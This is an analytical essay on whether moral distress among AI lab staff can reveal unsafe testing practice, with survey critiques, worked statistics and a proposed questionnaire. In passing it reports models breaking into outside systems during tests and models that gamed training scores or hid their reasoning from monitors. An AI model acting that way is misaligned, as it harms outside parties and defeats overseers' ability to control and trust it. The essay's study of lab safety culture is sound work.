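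Two senior Anthropic employees publicly supported much of what Coxon had written. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Nobody can check Hubinger's personal forecast in advance, but the statement about alignment is closer to a safety report because it concerns the state of work that Hubinger leads and that other specialists could examine.

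Samuel Marks, who runs a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that concern tends to rise with an employee's seniority. Marks thinks commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors are what keep companies building AI. Senior staff may be more worried because they see more evidence, or because the people who worried about AI earliest have been at the company longest. Either way, a team of senior researchers could seem more distressed than a team of new recruits at the same lab, even if both teams worked equally safely.

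Hubinger and Marks were both frightened, but they were able to write these things under their own names while still employed by Anthropic. At the time, they did not seem to think they would lose their jobs for it.

Others doubt that fear of extinction is the right response, or even a typical one. Security experts told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, whose main concern was not an existential threat. This does not contradict Hubinger and Marks, because most AI researchers don't work at frontier labs, and someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe can still worry more from day to day about something else.

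In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. The letter is better evidence than one resignation that the concern was widespread, but it mainly shows what the signatories wanted and gives little evidence of how they felt or whether their own work was being blocked. They were also a minority of lab employees. Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees by November, so the signatories would have made up about a quarter of its staff even if they had all worked there.

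### Leave and counselling at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests frontier models from outside the companies. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of its employees had taken leave because of mental health difficulties or had received professional counselling. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to intense testing before the release of new models and the unexpected speed at which AI was improving and spreading as causes. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), a Korean newspaper article, summarises the report (이, 2026).

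The first cause is overwork and the second is probably fear. Testers could experience either without anyone stopping them from doing what they thought was right. "Several" employees is also too vague for us to know whether mental health leave was more common at the institute than in other demanding jobs.

Moral distress is still plausible at the institute, because the companies decide when to release a model. A tester who thinks a model needs two more weeks could be in the same position as the evaluator at a lab, except that the manager who says no would work for another organisation. Production pressure from the labs could therefore distress the institute's staff even if the institute's own safety culture is good.

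Overwork among testers is a safety problem in itself, but the institute could check for it by counting hours worked and models tested, without a distress questionnaire.

### Fears about models that no one has released

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic described them to an Axios journalist. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources described models that cheated to earn a higher score in training or hid their real reasoning from the people monitoring them.

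These fears are about particular models, which makes them more useful than fears about AI in general. An investigator with access to the company's records could look for the tests in which a model hid its reasoning and ask what the company did next.

Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This resembles moral distress, but executives had not yet made the decision these employees feared. The models were still unreleased when Mills wrote, so staff who opposed releasing them had not been overruled. Staff who thought the company should not have trained the models, or should not be using them internally, had more reason to feel overruled.

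In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt its own interests. The spokesperson also noted that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The staff's fears about profit should fade if the companies keep these promises, but will have been justified if they don't.

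The sources are a small share of the people who might have spoken. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about half a percent of its employees, and some did not work at either company. Worried people are also more likely than satisfied people to talk to a journalist. Anonymous sources can give details that a named employee would not risk giving, but readers cannot judge how close each source was to the tests.

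Similar doubts apply to Nolan's report on Anthropic's culture, in which three former employees and two other people familiar with the company described its struggle to stay focused on safety as it grew. A spokesperson responded that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". That description could fit a company with the most powerful models even if it also had the most careful testers.

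### The survey of silence in meetings

The most quoted figure about AI staff comes from a Movchan Agency survey. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up seemed professionally risky, and that 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% cited fear of losing shares their employer had promised them.

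There are several reasons not to rely on this figure. If it were sound, it would be the strongest available evidence that AI staff are blocked from acting, because fear of reprisal is a constraint. It would also support the worry that staff silence can hide a problem from executives.

The headline figure of 82% includes people who kept quiet about concerns over capability or accuracy as well as safety, such as someone who once said nothing when a colleague exaggerated what a product could do. The question also covers the respondent's whole time in such meetings, so the 28% who had kept quiet only once might have done so years ago, at a company they have since left. Being silent once in a long career is probably common in most professions.

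"AI workers" could mean anyone from a researcher at OpenAI to a salesperson at a company that adds a chatbot to its website. Mousicos reports the main results, but not how many people were surveyed or how Movchan found them. With 100 randomly chosen respondents, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 90%, and with 1,000, from about 80% to 84%. But these ranges only apply to a random sample, and a large sample does not help if the respondents don't represent AI workers as a whole.

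Suppose that 70% of AI workers have kept quiet at least once, and that they are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about it. If 20% of them and 10% of the others answer, then for every 1,000 workers, Movchan would hear from 140 who had kept quiet and 30 who had not, which gives a result of 82%. If the true figure were 50%, those who had kept quiet would have to be about four and a half times as likely to answer to produce the same result. That is less plausible, but it could happen if the invitation mentioned fear of speaking up.

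Movchan also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the survey on its own blog, and an agency gains more publicity from a figure of 82% than from one of 30%. Many respondents said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position, and nearly a quarter thought their employer exaggerated what its AI could do. Those findings are useful to anyone who sells advice on how companies present themselves. This isn't evidence that Movchan made the figures up, but the agency had little reason to ask questions that might have produced less striking results.

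The survey also found that 72% would support a pause in developing more capable AI. People could hold this policy opinion out of fear, caution or loyalty to an employer that was falling behind. The survey does not show how many respondents were distressed. For now, it is a reason to ask the same question again, with a random sample from each lab and a time frame such as "in the past three months".

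### Do staff have the power to change things?

People who can change what worries them have less cause for moral distress, even if they remain afraid. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of researchers with great influence over OpenAI and other leading companies. They are scarce, and the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep such people.

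After some researchers openly criticised a political group that supports AI development, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Staff also say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California that would require independent audits. Researchers at Anthropic complicated their company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

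It is hard to tell how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's policies depend mainly on how quickly its technology is advancing. Executives have also faced a growing political backlash against AI, which might have led them to accept regulation anyway. But one source close to the US administration does think the researchers had influence, and complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI.

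These examples concern donations, laws and contracts, and do not show that an evaluator can delay a release. Most staff also lack the bargaining power of a researcher whom every competitor wants to hire. A junior tester who is easy to replace might see a famous colleague criticise the company online and still be afraid to do the same in a meeting. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn, which the company attributed to their handling of sensitive information, may have made others more careful.

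The public testimony comes largely from people who have left or who are valuable enough to speak freely, the people a manager can least easily overrule. We know the least about the staff with the least power, who are the most likely to have moral distress. A confidential questionnaire would be more informative if a lab gave it to everyone who tests models, including contractors.

### Which came first, the alarm or the incidents?

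In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models had broken into real computer systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions outside the companies, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. If distress works as a leading indicator, it should have risen before these incidents. There are no distress scores to test this with, but the public statements are dated, so their timing can be compared with that of the incidents.

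| Date | Event | What it mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Leike resigns from OpenAI and says the team lacked computing power | Blocked action |
| January 2025 | Adler, who has left OpenAI, says the pace of AI development is terrifying | Fear |
| February 2026 | Sharma resigns from Anthropic | Fear, only partly of AI |
| July 2026 | More than 1,300 employees sign a letter asking for ways to slow down | Fear, and a wish for a new policy |
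| 30 July to 9 September 2026 | Anthropic discloses four cases in which its models broke into outside systems | Incidents |
| About 8 September 2026 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and Hubinger and Marks support him | Fear |
| 22 September 2026 | The Financial Times reports leave and counselling at the AI Security Institute | Overwork and fear |
| 24 November 2026 | Axios reports on unreleased models | Fear, including fear of being overruled |

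The alarm came first, and it is older than the table suggests. The people who founded Anthropic in 2021 had left OpenAI largely because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, found that the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

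But warnings repeated over five years do little to help decide when to act. Anyone who took each one as a sign of an imminent accident would have been wrong in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Distress can work as a leading indicator only if it is lower when conditions are safer, and public statements do not show whether it was.

The earlier warnings were also about other problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Leike's complaint was about computing power for research at a different company. Like Ed Pierson's warning about the Boeing factory, the earlier warnings did not predict the accidents that followed. A more useful warning would have come from an engineer who wanted to check the connection before a test and was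 told there was no time, but no such warning is publicly known.

The July letter and the first of Anthropic's disclosures came so close together that we can infer little from their order. Employees may have known about an incident before the public did, and that could have prompted some of them to sign. Nolan's first article attributes the letter to growing concern, and treats the letter as one reason companies then paused some of their training.

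The evidence suggests that incidents increased alarm in the autumn of 2026. Marks cited the break-ins when supporting Coxon, and Nolan reports that the break-ins had frightened many lab researchers. A survey taken in September would have recorded the effect of the summer's events, which is the same difficulty Beus and colleagues found with injuries and safety climate.

Publicity may have made the increase look larger than it was. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after Coxon's post, which grew further when the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown. A week after the post, TIME ran a cover story on the alarm inside the industry, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). Once journalists start looking for worried employees, they will find more of them, even if no more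 employees are worried than before.

The companies could still learn more about the order of events by checking messages, test logs and internal reports from before the summer to see whether anyone had questioned the security of the test environments, and what answer they received. An investigator should also examine the same kinds of records for tests that went well, because engineers may raise such doubts before almost every test.

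## When would high or low distress mislead?

Distress can help identify unsafe practice only if it is more common where practice is unsafe. High distress misleads when staff in careful teams are distressed anyway. Low distress misleads when staff in careless teams have stopped minding or the people who minded have left. All of this can happen in hospitals, but some features of AI labs make it more likely there.

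### How a lab differs from a ward

| | Hospital ward | Frontier AI lab | Likely effect on distress at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| When harm becomes visible | Often within hours or days | Perhaps months later, or never | Mistaken worry and mistaken calm both last longer |
| Professional standards | Shared training and codes of ethics | Little agreement on how much testing is enough | Varies more from person to person |
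| Why staff joined | Seldom because they feared medicine | Sometimes because they feared AI | Higher, even in careful teams |
| What keeps them there | Salary, colleagues and vocation | The same, plus shares that may be worth a fortune | Unhappy staff stay, or find reasons not to be unhappy |
| What blocks them | Usually a manager, a physician or a shortage | A manager, or a race between companies | Partly the same in every team |

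A nurse who thinks a dose is wrong may see the patient get worse that afternoon, or see that the patient is fine and stop worrying. The evaluator who wanted two more weeks of testing may never learn whether criminals used an ability the tests missed. Distance may also make harm less troubling. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) describes experiments in which people were less willing to obey orders to hurt someone when the victim's pain was more evident. An evaluator could therefore be less distressed than a nurse by a decision that endangers far more people.

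People who see a shortened test as a purely technical matter won't report moral distress over it, though a colleague might. Nurses disagree about good care too, but they learn a common code. *Beyond the Algorithm* describes a 2023 survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries, who widely accepted principles such as transparency and privacy, but few practitioners had any formal education in ethics. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) cites studies in which ethical guidelines did not change technology professionals' behavior, and in which practitioners did not treat ethics as a concern while developing models, even if they cared about it personally. These findings are about the industry in general, and staff at frontier labs probably talk about safety more.

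Money could raise or lower a team's distress score. In September 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares, Nolan reported that the listing might value the company at close to $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. An evaluator with shares in such a company has a strong reason to stay even if distressed, which would keep the score high, but also a strong reason to decide that the tests were good enough, which could lower it. Once staff can sell their shares, some of the distressed ones may leave, and the score could drop for purely financial reasons.

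The race between companies is a different kind of obstacle from a manager's order. In *Moral Distress and Austerity*, Morley, Ives and Bradbury-Jones (2019) separate avoidable causes of distress from unavoidable ones. A nurse they interviewed described a Christmas when the unit kept patients sedated because it had too few staff to look after them awake. More money would have solved that problem, but staff would still have to decide when to stop life support. The race is avoidable in principle, since companies or governments could agree to slow down, but every team faces it, and the head of a testing team has no practical way to avoid it.

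### Does the concept assume that the distressed person is right?

Johnstone and Hutchinson objected that Jameton's definition of moral distress assumes the nurse is right, and in 2015 they argued that nursing should abandon the concept. According to Brown and Solbakk, Johnstone and Hutchinson feared that nurses would impose personal views on other people and cause preventable harm. They also thought that nurses may overestimate how powerless they are, or how risky it is to disagree. Morley (2018), in *What is "moral distress" in nursing?*, reports their further concern that nurses who assume they are right may never learn to discuss ethical questions well.

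The objection also applies to AI labs. If a lab delayed every release that distressed an evaluator, its most anxious evaluator would have a veto. Delay can also do harm, for example when the new model has better safeguards than the one it would replace.

One reply is to keep the narrow definition but require only a belief. McCarthy and Monteverde (2018), in *The Standard Account of Moral Distress and Why We Should Keep It*, define a person as morally distressed if they believe that something wrong is happening and feel unable to act otherwise, whether or not they are right. They quote a nurse from one of the earliest studies who was clearly distressed but still wondered, "What if I'm wrong?" This answers the logical complaint, but a manager still has to find out whether the belief is true.

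Morley and colleagues reply that their broad definition avoids the problem, because moral distress that includes uncertainty need not set a nurse who knows best against everyone else. They cite two clinicians who found that coming to see a difficult case as a disagreement between well-meaning people helped the team reach agreement. The broad definition seems a good way to start a conversation, but a score that mixes uncertainty with constraint is harder to interpret.

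A third group of writers would ask whether the distress is justified. Newham (2020), in *Morality, normativity and measuring moral distress*, suggests making justification a condition of moral distress, but doubts that anyone can yet usefully measure moral distress on its own. He would instead measure ordinary psychological distress, then talk to the people with high scores about the causes. Brown and Solbakk compare justified distress to grief over a real loss, and unjustified distress to a phobia. For them, distress fits the situation only if the person really ought to do something and really cannot.

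Those two questions should be asked separately about the evaluator. If two more weeks of testing would have turned up nothing, the alarm about the model was false, but if the manager refused without looking at the unclear results, the next refusal could be a serious mistake. If the manager would have agreed to a delay but the evaluator was too frightened to ask, nobody blocked the test, but the lab still has a problem because its managers will not hear about the next unclear result either. The distress is a false alarm in every respect only if the evaluator could object, the manager considered the objection, and the decision was sound.

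### Why a careful lab may have a high score

Ranking labs by distress can put a more careful lab below a less careful one. A lab with a reputation for safety attracts people who worry about AI, and they are more likely to stay if the lab takes their worries seriously. It may also set higher standards. If a lab requires six weeks of testing and a manager allows five, its evaluators may be upset, while nobody at a lab where one week is normal feels that anything is missing.

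Widespread fear also weakens the signal within a lab. Suppose a lab has 100 teams, 20 of them unsafe, and flags every team whose distress score is above a cut-off. These figures and all others in the rest of this section are invented. In the first column, sensitivity (the share of unsafe teams flagged) and specificity (the share of safe teams not flagged) are both 70%. In the second, specificity falls to 40% because people in safe teams are frightened of the technology.

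| | Specificity 70% | Specificity 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe teams flagged | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Safe teams flagged | 24 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Share of flagged teams that are unsafe | 14 of 38, or 37% | 14 of 62, or 23% |
| Share of unflagged teams that are unsafe | 6 of 62, or 10% | 6 of 38, or 16% |

If *p* is the share of all teams that are unsafe, the general formula is:

Share of flagged teams that are unsafe = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

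Even in the better case, most flagged teams are safe. That may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a conversation, since an inspector who followed the flags would still find unsafe teams almost twice as often as the 20% expected from picking at random. If only 23% of flagged teams are unsafe, the flags are hardly worth having.

The figures in the second column are slightly too pessimistic, because people in unsafe teams would be frightened too. If that raised sensitivity to 90%, the lab would flag 18 unsafe teams and 48 safe ones, so 27% of the flagged teams would be unsafe.

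The lab can also correct for the fear if it is evenly spread. If it adds 20 points to everyone's score, the lab can raise its cut-off by 20 points and flag the same teams as before. Fear damages the signal when it varies between teams for reasons unrelated to how safely they work. Seniority could be one such reason, if senior staff are more worried, as Samuel Marks of Anthropic has said. A team recruited from the AI safety community could also have a high score from its first day.

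### Why an unsafe team may have a low score

Low distress sometimes means that people are comfortable with their work. Morley describes interviews with 19 critical-care nurses who considered themselves skilled and comfortable in caring for dying patients. Moral distress did not come up as a theme, although this work distresses many nurses. They had an average of 17 years' experience and saw themselves as integral to the decisions. The researchers had sought out comfortable nurses, so the study cannot show how common such nurses are, but it does show that people can do morally hard work without distress when they have a real say in it.

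Other people are calm because they have found a way not to blame themselves. Bandura calls this moral disengagement. People normally avoid doing what they think is wrong because they would condemn themselves for it. Disengagement switches off the self-condemnation and leaves their moral standards as they were. Bandura describes several ways of doing this, and most of them are easy to imagine at an AI lab:

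| Form of disengagement | What an evaluator might think after signing |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "We have to stay ahead so that a careful company wins." |
| Mild language | "We didn't skip the test. We moved it to after launch." |
| Flattering comparison | "Other labs test far less than we do." |
| Displaced responsibility | "My manager made the decision." |
| Diffused responsibility | "Ten people approved this release." |
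| Playing down the harm | "Nobody has ever been hurt by one of our models." |

Large organisations can make it easy for staff not to feel responsible for harm. Bandura (1999) points out in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* that considerate people can contribute to harm when each does one small, separate part of the work. At a lab, one person may run the test, another choose the pass mark and a third write the summary that an executive reads. Each task looks harmless, and perhaps none of the three feels responsible for the release.

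An excuse of this kind can also be true. Perhaps the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead. Bandura's theory explains how people come to feel calm, but doesn't settle whether they should. Not all frontier lab staff have talked themselves out of their fears, since Marks and Hubinger described theirs in public. Bandura's examples are mostly wars, atrocities and laboratory experiments, which are very different from a shortened software test.

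Two interview studies come closer to ordinary work. *Moral neutralization* (Hakimi, Joolaee and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 25 nurses at four Iranian hospitals and describes a path from discouragement to indifference. A head nurse harshly penalised one nurse for properly doing a task that the ward usually left to cleaners and relatives. Another nurse was supposed to record a patient's heart rhythm every three hours, but made all three recordings at once and stamped them with different times. A third had once found it very hard to reduce a patient's ventilator support when a physician ordered it, and now did so "without thinking about it".

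The false time stamps are especially worrying because a hospital that checked its records against a distress survey would have found nothing wrong in either. Evaluators who no longer cared could falsify a test report in the same way.

*Just pee in the diaper* (Lund, Malmedal and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 30 staff from 17 Norwegian nursing homes. Some coped with their distress by working faster and accepting neglect, such as putting a larger diaper on a resident because there might be no time to take them to the toilet. Others withdrew emotionally or kept away from residents. This eased their distress for a while but allowed the neglect to continue. Both studies relied on what people remembered and chose to tell an interviewer, and neither measured distress as it changed. If they are right, distress in a deteriorating team first rises and then falls, so a single low score could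 come from a team with no problem or from one that has had a problem for years.

Staff may also stay calm because they don't see a danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed all seven crew members. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had not expected hot gas to damage them. When it did, on the second shuttle flight in 1981, they studied the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety and kept flying. Later flights came back with worse damage, and each time the engineers expanded the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved had mostly followed the rules and thought the shuttle was safe to fly, so they saw no wrongdoing to excuse.

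A distress survey in 1983 would probably have missed the problem with the rings. By July 1985 at least one engineer at the booster manufacturer, Roger Boisjoly, was alarmed enough to warn managers in writing of a catastrophe. The night before the launch, he and several colleagues argued against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. Distress came before the disaster, but only after years of growing risk, and only among so few people that an average for the whole workforce would have hidden it.

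The same gradual change could happen at AI labs. Suppose a lab releases a model that behaved oddly in one test out of a hundred, and nothing bad happens. Two odd results may then seem acceptable for the next model, and four for the one after. Evaluators who joined recently may be the only ones who find this strange.

Numbness in unsafe teams can damage the signal more than fear in safe ones. If specificity is back at 70%, but so many people in the unsafe teams have stopped minding that sensitivity falls to 30%, the lab flags 6 unsafe teams and 24 safe ones out of the same 100. Only 20% of the flagged teams are unsafe, which is no better than picking at random. If sensitivity falls to 20%, only 4 of the 28 flagged teams, or 14%, are unsafe, and an inspector would do better to pick teams at random than to visit the flagged ones.

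### When the distressed staff leave

Suppose 12 of the 40 people in a department are distressed because managers keep cutting tests short. Eight of those 12 resign, and the lab replaces them with people who are not troubled by the practice. Four of the 40 are now distressed, so the rate of distress has fallen from 30% to 10%, although the managers are still cutting tests short.

The lab could avoid this mistake by tracking the same people over time. Of the 32 who stayed, 4 were distressed before the resignations and 4 afterwards, so the rate was 12.5% both times. The lab could also count everyone who worked in the department during the year, which gives 12 distressed people out of 48, or 25%. Either figure would show that the apparent improvement came from replacing people.

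Hiring can produce the opposite error, raising the distress rate even though the testing hasn't changed. If eight untroubled people leave for ordinary reasons, and the department replaces them with eight safety researchers who were already worried about AI, 20 of the 40 are distressed and the rate rises from 30% to 50%.

A survey of current staff misses people who have already quit. Lund and colleagues had to search for people who had quit nursing homes for reasons of conscience, and found three of them through colleagues. We do not know how often distressed people leave AI labs, or whether leaving relieves them, as it may have relieved the Swedish hospital staff in the study by Fischer Grönlund and colleagues.

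### Which comparisons stay informative?

Comparing distress at a lab with distress at a hospital, or at another lab, is the least reliable, because the staff differ in why they joined, what they earn and what they regard as normal. Comparing senior with junior staff has similar problems. Teams within one lab are easier to compare, since they are under the same competitive pressure and the same executives, but only if they hire similar people for similar work.

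It is probably most informative to compare a team's score with its own earlier score, counting the same people both times. Fears they already had when they joined affect both scores and largely cancel out. News can still affect the result, as the break-ins by AI models probably did in 2026, so the lab should also check how distress changed in the rest of the company. Suppose the share of distressed people rises from 20% to 45% in a team of 20, and from 20% to 35% in the rest of the lab over the same few months. General alarm probably explains about 15 points of the team's rise. The other 10 points amount to two people, which could easily be chance, but it is still worth spending an afternoon talking to them.

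New staff are worth tracking separately because they have not yet got used to how the team works. If they arrive calm and are distressed six months later, something they encountered on the job is a more likely explanation than a general fear of AI.

A fall in distress needs checking as much as a rise does. The fall is good news if evaluators now get the testing time they ask for. But if they have stopped asking, or the people who used to ask have left, the team may be less safe than when its distress score was high.

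## What could an AI lab measure?

A lab could ask its staff every few months whether particular things had happened at work, such as approving a safety test they thought was inadequate, and compare the answers with its own records. No frontier lab appears to have published results from such a survey. The questionnaire below is an untested proposal, so its scores can't yet show whether a team is safe or unsafe.

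### A proposed questionnaire

Most of the items describe events rather than feelings, because events were the better guide to perceived safety among the Swedish nurses. All of them cover only the past three months.

| | In the past three months, did this happen? | Where the lab could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I approved a safety evaluation that I thought was inadequate. | Approval forms and test logs |
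| 2 | Someone stopped or cancelled a safety test before I thought it was complete. | Planned and actual testing time |
| 3 | The company released or began using a model that differed from the version we tested, and I thought it needed new tests. | Version numbers |
| 4 | A summary for decision-makers left out or played down a result that I thought they needed. | Drafts of the summary |
| 5 | The company made an exception to its safety framework that I thought was unjustified. | List of exceptions |
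| 6 | Work went ahead although a safety problem that someone had reported was still unresolved. | Problem reports |
| 7 | I could not get the computing power, staff or access I needed for a safety task. | Requests and allocations |
| 8 | How worried are you about (a) how this company is handling safety in a particular piece of work, and (b) what advanced AI could do, whichever company builds it? | For (a), records of that work |

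The safety framework in item 5 is a company's published plan for which tests and safeguards its models need.

Items 2 and 3 reflect complaints that insiders have already made. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, has collected 16 cases in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. In April 2025, some of these insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations from months to days and tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released. They also recalled a six-month testing period in which dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A few days of testing would probably have missed them. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm any of these accounts.

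For items 1 to 7, people answer "no", "once", "two or three times", "more often" or "my job did not involve this". The last option matters because a "no" from someone who never approves evaluations is not evidence that the evaluations are adequate. Anyone who reports an event then answers four more questions about the most serious occasion:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What stopped you from doing what you thought was right? | A deadline; a manager's decision; a lack of staff, computing power or access; a rule; fear of the consequences; nothing |
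| How distressing was it? | 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely) |
| Whom did you tell? | Nobody; a colleague; a manager; a formal reporting channel |
| What followed? (Choose all that apply.) | The company changed its plan; someone considered my objection and explained the decision; nobody answered; people treated me worse; too early to say |

The option "people treated me worse" should include examples such as duller work or fewer invitations to meetings. An employee quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using the official channels.

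The evaluator who wanted two more weeks would report one event, give a manager's decision as the cause, rate the distress 4, and say that they objected to the manager but got no proper answer. A colleague with the same doubts who said nothing might also report one event and a distress rating of 4, but give fear of the consequences as the cause and say that they told nobody. The two would get the same score on the MMD-HP, which multiplies frequency by distress. But the lab needs to look at how the evaluator's manager makes decisions and why the colleague was afraid to object, so it should keep the answers separate rather than combine them into one score.

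A simple headline figure for each team would be the share of respondents who reported at least one event from items 1 to 7 and said something had stopped them from doing what they thought was right. The figure leaves out people who could have delayed an evaluation but chose not to.

Item 8 separates objections to the lab's own practice from fear of AI in general. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement lab employees signed that July, shows why this is necessary. It asks for international action and describes the competitive pressure on every company and country, but doesn't complain about how any particular lab tests its models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, and he presumably has more say over that company's research than almost anyone else. Someone who fully agreed with the statement could truthfully answer 0 to part (a) and 4 to part (b).

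Some people will find the distinction artificial, because they think their company's participation in the race is itself the unsafe practice. They should rate both parts highly. Part (a) could then include a follow-up question about which piece of work they have in mind, since an inspector can do little with an objection to the whole enterprise.

The form should also tell people how to report an urgent danger straight away. Otherwise the lab might not read a warning until after the model's release.

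### How wording changes the answers

Two large surveys give very different impressions of how much AI researchers worry about human extinction. In a University College London (UCL) survey in the summer of 2024, 3,718 people wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on which of three versions of the question people saw, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

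The same person could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Respondents could name only one worry in the open question, but everyone was asked for a probability of extinction, including people who would never have mentioned it. The researchers also surveyed different groups a year apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

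The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, lists separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk (3.4%) gives 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true total is probably a little lower, because one answer could belong to up to three categories.

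O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. A lab looking for unsafe practice can avoid this dispute, because an evaluator's estimate of the chance of extinction is not evidence about whether a manager cut a test short.

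Even the format of the answer can greatly change people's estimates. AI Impacts describes a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and being asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts knows of only one study that found this effect.

Other recent surveys show the problem with putting several things into one question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines people who want to slow the work with people who want to stop it. The Movchan Agency's question about silence in meetings, which Mousicos reported, similarly combined three kinds of concern. Differences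 in wording also make surveys hard to compare. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77% across five differently worded polls.

A lab could borrow some precautions from AI Impacts, which had people take its survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. Ten evaluators could do this with the proposed items, and might disagree about what counts as an "inadequate" evaluation. AI Impacts has also kept its questions almost identical from year to year, so that differences in the answers are not caused by differences in wording. Item 8 should come last, because thinking about the end of the world may affect how people answer questions about their manager.

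The form could end with an open question, such as "What one safety problem here most needs attention?" The answers might reveal a problem the list missed. But the lab should be wary of counting them, since the counts would depend on how someone sorted the answers.

### Results from a small team

Suppose that 20 people in a team of 25 answer the questionnaire, and that 6 of them report an event in which something stopped them from doing what they thought was right. That is 30%. Statisticians have several ways to calculate the uncertainty in a figure like this. The simplest works badly in small groups, and would give a range of zero width if nobody reported an event. The Wilson interval is better. If *p* is the share who report an event, *n* is the number of respondents and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the formula is:

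Interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 6 people out of 20, this gives about 15% to 52%.

| People who answered | People reporting an event | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 7% to 59% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 22% to 40% |

The interval estimates the underlying rate of such events under the team's current conditions, assuming the 20 people who answered are a random sample. A manager who wants to know what share of these 25 people had an event this quarter should instead use the range from 24% (6 of 25, if none of the five who didn't answer had one) to 44% (11 of 25, if all five did). This range assumes that everyone who answered was accurate. To judge whether the team is worse than another, the manager needs the wider interval, and even that assumes the five missing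 people are like the others.

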